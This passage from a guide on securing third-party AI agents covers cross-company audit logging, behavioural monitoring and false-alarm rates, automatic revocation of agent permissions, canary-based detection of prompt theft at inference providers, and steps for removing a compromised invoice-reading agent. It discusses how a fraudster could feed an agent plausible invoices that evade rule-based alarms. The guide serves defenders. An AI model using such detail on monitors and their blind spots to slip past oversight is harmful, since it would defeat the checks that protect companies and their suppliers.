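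| Record | In the $8,000 fraud | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The task of extracting invoices and changes of bank from new email | The start-up |
| Acting identity | The accounts under which the reader and the bank-details agent worked | The manufacturer |
| Delegated authority | The permission that let the bank-details agent edit the record | The manufacturer and the business-software vendor |
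| Component versions | The reader's release, its model and its tool descriptions | The start-up and the model provider |
| Message received | The fraudster's email, and the report that reached the bank-details agent | The manufacturer has the email, and the vendor may have the report |
| Result | The old and new account numbers | The manufacturer |

Suppose each company logs only what happens on its own systems. The vendor's log shows that the bank-details agent received a report at 10:42 and changed an account number. The start-up's log shows that the reader handled three emails between 10:38 and 10:43 and sent two reports. The model provider's log shows requests from the start-up's account but doesn't mention the manufacturer. If the start-up's clock is three minutes slow, the investigator can't tell which email led to the edit, even though the entries are otherwise accurate.

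The easiest remedy is for the manufacturer's mail software to give each email a random number, which every company copies into its own log entries. Each company can also log a hash of every message it sends or receives. If the sender's and receiver's hashes match, both logs describe the same message, and the companies can check this without showing each other customer data. A company could still alter its log afterwards, but the signed records that Liu and Yu propose would make this much harder. The agencies recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents. This is practical when one company governs all the agents, but competitors are unlikely to agree on who should keep a shared log.

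Someone also has to turn logging on. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes how criminals used companies' stolen cloud credentials to get free use of Amazon's Bedrock model service. None of the victims examined by the security firm Permiso had turned on full logging, and the default logs left out prompts and outputs, so the victims couldn't see what the thieves had done. Permiso then leaked one of its own keys with logging on, and recorded more than 75,000 successful requests in two days. The default may have changed since, but a buyer can check it in a few minutes.

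Full logs are also valuable to thieves. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* reports that an AI coding agent at Together AI, which hosts models for other companies, exposed a credential on GitHub. An outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts from June and July 2026. The manufacturer already has the emails, so it needs to store only the reader's short reports, each with a reference, a time and a version number, which adds little to this risk.

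### Watching how an agent behaves

Unlike logs, which help after a loss, behavioural monitoring is meant to catch a problem while it is happening. A program records what an agent normally does, such as how many reports it sends and at what hours, and raises an alarm when the agent departs from this baseline.

This is difficult with agents because their behavior varies even when nothing is wrong. The agencies note that an agent can act differently on prompts that look identical. Suppose the manufacturer tracks ten measures for each of its three agents, and each measure leaves its normal range on 1% of days by chance. That would produce about 75 false alarms in a year of 250 working days, with at least one on 26% of days if the measures are independent. The analyst estimates about a 13% chance that any of the three agents is compromised in that year. Even if a compromise always set off an alarm,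 only about one alarm in 600 would be real.

Rules about an agent's effects raise far fewer false alarms than baselines for its wording or sequence of steps, because an honest agent can vary a good deal without breaking them. For example, the invoice reader shouldn't report more invoices than its folder holds, and nobody should use its token from a server outside the start-up's list. But rules catch only the problems someone anticipated, and a thief who sends a few plausible invoices a day may break none of them. The manufacturer therefore needs some baselines too. If they suddenly produce a run of mild alarms, that may also mean the start-up has changed the model.

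The agencies recommend cutting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. A program outside the agent has to make the cut, and the agent must not be able to restore its own permissions. How much to cut should depend on how reliable the alarm is:

- If the reader's token appears on an unknown server, the program revokes the token at once.
- If the reader reports more changes of bank than usual, the program holds those reports until someone has looked at them.

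Holding a report for 15 minutes causes little disruption, and 75 false alarms a year would take about 19 hours of staff time. If every alarm switched the reader off for the day, the reader would be out of use for about a quarter of the year. A fraudster could also send strange emails just to stop the manufacturer paying its suppliers, so an automatic shutoff should hold work rather than discard it.

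### The prompt thefts behind OpenRouter

An agent can behave normally while someone copies everything it sends to its model. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many inference providers, the companies that run the models. These providers are fourth parties to anyone who buys an agent that uses OpenRouter.

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) describes how the security firm Dragos put a canary in each of about two million prompts. Each canary was a web link or fake credential that appeared nowhere else, so any use of it meant that someone had read that prompt.

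| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-July | The earliest of three breaches at inference providers began |
| Late October | A thief copied every test request that one provider received during a few short periods, and tried some of the fake keys within hours |
| 19 November | Dragos published its findings |
| 22 November | OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers |
| 1 December | OpenRouter still hadn't named the three |

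None of the three providers knew they had been breached until the researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Even a strict contract clause requiring them to report incidents wouldn't have helped their customers, because a supplier can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Some of the stolen requests carried a "Zero Data Retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the provider from storing the prompt, but it didn't protect them from a thief who copied requests as they arrived.

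OpenRouter says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It withdrew 125 endpoints (a provider's connections for particular models) from Zero Data Retention, some as a precaution, and notified every customer that might be affected. Withdrawn endpoints must pass a check before they can be relisted. OpenRouter is also adapting the researchers' method for continued testing.

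The names of the removed providers are uncertain. ENTER.CO says they were Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. All three companies published notices that OpenRouter links to, which may explain the confusion. Novita's notice describes an unintended change of fourth party, in which a routing error sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself from 28 May to 11 November.

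Customers could choose their providers by hand, and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that they could also exclude any that might store data, though the default setting allowed such providers. But customers had no direct way to see a provider forwarding or leaking a request, and they could have learned very little from the answers they received. A customer that had planted its own fake keys might have been alerted in late October, about three weeks before Dragos published.

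Planting bait more often makes it more likely to catch a thief who copies traffic only briefly. If the thief copies traffic for two hours, one piece of bait a day, sent at a random time, has about an 8% chance of being copied, while one every hour is certain to be. Bait reveals the theft only if the thief uses it. For the invoice reader, the analyst could put an otherwise unused email address in a test invoice and watch for messages to it. Links are less reliable bait because a supplier's security system may open them automatically, as MiniMax says its own did with some links in requests.

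### Removing an agent

The manufacturer may remove an agent because of a breach, a failed test or the end of a contract. The steps are the same in each case:

1. Stop new tasks. Staff stop copying mail to the reader's folder and freeze any payments that depend on its reports.
2. Revoke its tokens, including refresh tokens, at the service that issued them.
3. Rotate (replace) every password and key that the agent could read, starting with those that could do the most harm.
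4. Cut its message links. The agents that receive its reports should refuse its account, and staff should set aside any reports still waiting.
5. Check stored memory and shared data for anything the agent wrote since the last date when it was known to be sound.
6. Inform partners whose data the agent held or whose agents dealt with it, by telephone if the usual channel may be unsafe.
7. Restore the function by other means, such as entering invoices by hand.

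The freeze comes first in case a false report is already waiting for payment. In a planned removal, the manufacturer can run the replacement alongside the old agent for a few weeks before starting on the list.

People often underestimate the third step. An AI gateway is a program that connects a company's software to several models. Microsoft (2026) notes that LiteLLM, a common gateway, may hold keys for every model provider as well as connection details for databases. If someone breaks into the gateway, the company has to replace all of them.

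A breach at Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, shows what can happen while stolen credentials still work. According to Inc. Russia, a cloud company that Fireworks used had a security problem on 23 October 2026. Intruders entered Fireworks' development systems the next day, and Fireworks noticed them the same day. But they had obtained an access key that Cursor, a maker of coding software, had given to Fireworks, and they used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. Cursor blocked the last of their activity on 1 November, eight days after Fireworks noticed the intrusion. Uber, another customer, had to tell nearly 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken their personal data.

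Replacing stolen credentials can also be too slow, however well staff perform. The security blog post *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes attackers who stole 53 fake Amazon credentials from decoy servers over six days and tried each one within ten seconds of taking it. No one can replace a credential that quickly, so it is much better to keep credentials out of anything an agent can read.

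For the fifth step, the agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that staff can return a system to a known good state. But restoring last week's supplier records would also undo genuine changes. If the records show that 12 suppliers changed banks that week, staff should phone all 12 and reverse only the false changes. They should check other agents' memories in the same way.

The manufacturer has fewer options with the parts supplier's sales agent. It can close the agent's portal account, set aside its recent quotes and ask the supplier to have a person send new ones. Only the supplier can replace the secrets the agent holds.

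### Rehearsing the removal

The agencies also recommend testing the response to a compromised agent before one occurs. The manufacturer could start in the isolated copy and then switch off the real reader for half a day. A live rehearsal may reveal a dependency that nobody recorded, such as a weekly cash forecast that uses the reader's output. At least one rehearsal should begin at a weekend. Staff should time how long it takes from the supplier's first message until:

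- someone at the manufacturer reads it
- the payment system stops sending money
- the reader's old token fails
- the other agents refuse a test report from the reader's account
- staff have a full list of the secrets it could read
- staff process the first invoice by hand

The delay before anyone reads the message may well be the longest of these and the easiest to shorten. The start-up should have a telephone number that someone always answers and an email inbox that the reader can't open.

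### A breach report at 09:00

Suppose the start-up calls at 09:00 to say that an intruder controls its servers. The intruder can read the invoice folder and send false reports while posing as the reader. He also owns a cleaning company that registered as a supplier months ago. Its account details haven't changed recently, so the payment system won't hold its payments on those grounds.

| Time | Action | How staff confirm it |
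|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The analyst takes the call | She calls back on the number in the inventory |
| 09:05 | She freezes payments and stops copying mail to the folder | A small test payment stays in the queue |
| 09:10 | She revokes the reader's tokens | An old token fails |
| 09:15 | IT staff start replacing passwords that appear in the folder | Each old password fails |
| 09:30 | She blocks the reader's account at the other two agents and sets its waiting reports aside | Both agents refuse a test report |
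| 09:45 | Two colleagues compare recent payments with orders and telephone suppliers whose bank details changed | They call the bank as soon as they find a false payment |
| 11:00 | The purchasing manager tells the suppliers whose invoices were in the folder | Each supplier acknowledges the call |
| 13:00 | Staff enter invoices by hand and release the payments they have checked | Each payment matches an order |

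Suppose the thief starts sending false invoices at 09:00 and the purchasing agent accepts them all. The payment system allows five payments an hour. If the start-up had emailed on a Saturday and nobody had read the message until Monday, the reader would have stayed connected for two days. The table shows the most the thief could take.

| Limits in place | Access ends after one hour | Access ends after two days |
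|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a payment | $50,000 | $2.4 million |
| $10,000 a payment, with a stop after 20 payments until staff review them | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| $1,000 a payment, with the same stop | $5,000 | $20,000 |

A thief could use all five payments in the first few minutes, so responding in ten minutes instead of an hour doesn't lower the maximum loss. An early freeze can still stop payments that the agent has approved but the bank hasn't sent. Neither response time protects the 400 invoices in the folder, because the thief can copy them almost at once.

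The intruder may also have been inside the start-up for days before anyone called. The stop after 20 payments limits losses from before the call too, while a fast response can only limit later ones. The analyst should still be able to freeze payments without asking a manager, because a false alarm would only mean that the manufacturer pays some suppliers four hours late.
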